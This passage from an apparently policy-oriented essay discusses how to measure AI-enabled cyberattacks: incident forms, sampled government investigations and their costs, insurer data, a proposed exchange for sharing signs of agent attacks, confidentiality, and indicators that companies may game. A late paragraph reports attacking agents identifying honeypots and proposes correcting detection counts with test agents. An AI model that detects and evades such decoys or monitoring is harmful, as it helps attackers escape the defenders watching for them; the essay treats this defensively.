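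The form needs separate boxes for "none found" and "nobody looked". Abid and Nanda would treat an action as conventional when AI's role can't be confirmed, though they recommend giving a range when doubt remains. Their *forensic coverage score*, the share of the necessary records that investigators obtained, would be useful to add to the evidence question. They tested their measures only in two simulations, so nobody knows how often real investigators could fill in a form like this.

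### Who could collect it

Only governments can make organisations answer. The American reporting rule isn't final, so CISA could still plan to ask such questions, and it needn't ask everyone. If it received 2,100 reports a year, it could properly investigate a random tenth of them. At 20 hours each and $150 an hour, those 210 cases would cost about $630,000, very little compared with the £60 million Britain is spending on the first phase of its network of defensive agents. Asking all 2,100 victims to guess would be cheaper for CISA but would produce much worse data.

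Insurers can better establish the loss because they verify it before they pay. Allianz could build these questions into the AI code it is already developing. But insurers miss uninsured firms and losses below the deductible, so a government sample would still be necessary.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers and cloud platforms would share signs of attacks by AI agents. It would build on the existing Global Signal Exchange and add a common format for alerts. Its main purpose would be to stop attacks, but it could also improve statistics, because two providers that each saw half of an operation could recognise it as one attack and count it once. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* also supports such an exchange and argues that it should serve the public interest, since companies now share findings only when it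 suits them.

Neither the exchange nor the insurers would know both what the attackers typed and how much the victims lost. A national statistics office might be the best place to combine their records, because statisticians routinely link confidential data and publish only totals.

Confidentiality would still be a serious problem. Providers' logs contain innocent customers' conversations, and victims fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Publishing only totals protects most of them, but if a table shows one attack on a hospital in a small country in May, people there could probably identify the hospital. The office would have to merge small categories or delay publication, which would make the figures less useful as a warning.

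Attackers will also read about the indicators and adapt. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified 97% of honeypots when its instructions included clues about what to look for, but only 19% without them. Keeping the detection methods secret would slow attackers, but outsiders then couldn't check whether the definition had changed. It would be better for honeypot operators to run their own agents against the decoys every month. If the decoys detect 80% of the test agents in January and 40% in June, then 100 detections of attackers' agents in each month would imply about 125 such agents in January and 250 in June. This correction works only if the test agents resemble the ones criminals use.

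Indicators can also lose their value once people judge companies by them. A provider criticized for every victim in its matched logs has a reason to investigate fewer accounts, and a security chief whose bonus depends on repelling AI attacks has a reason to find more of them. Some AI companies have damage thresholds that would trigger costly precautions, and a company that estimates its own contribution could stay below its threshold by choosing convenient assumptions. Outside investigators should therefore pick the cases and grade them, and regulators should reward companies for complete records regardless of the totals.
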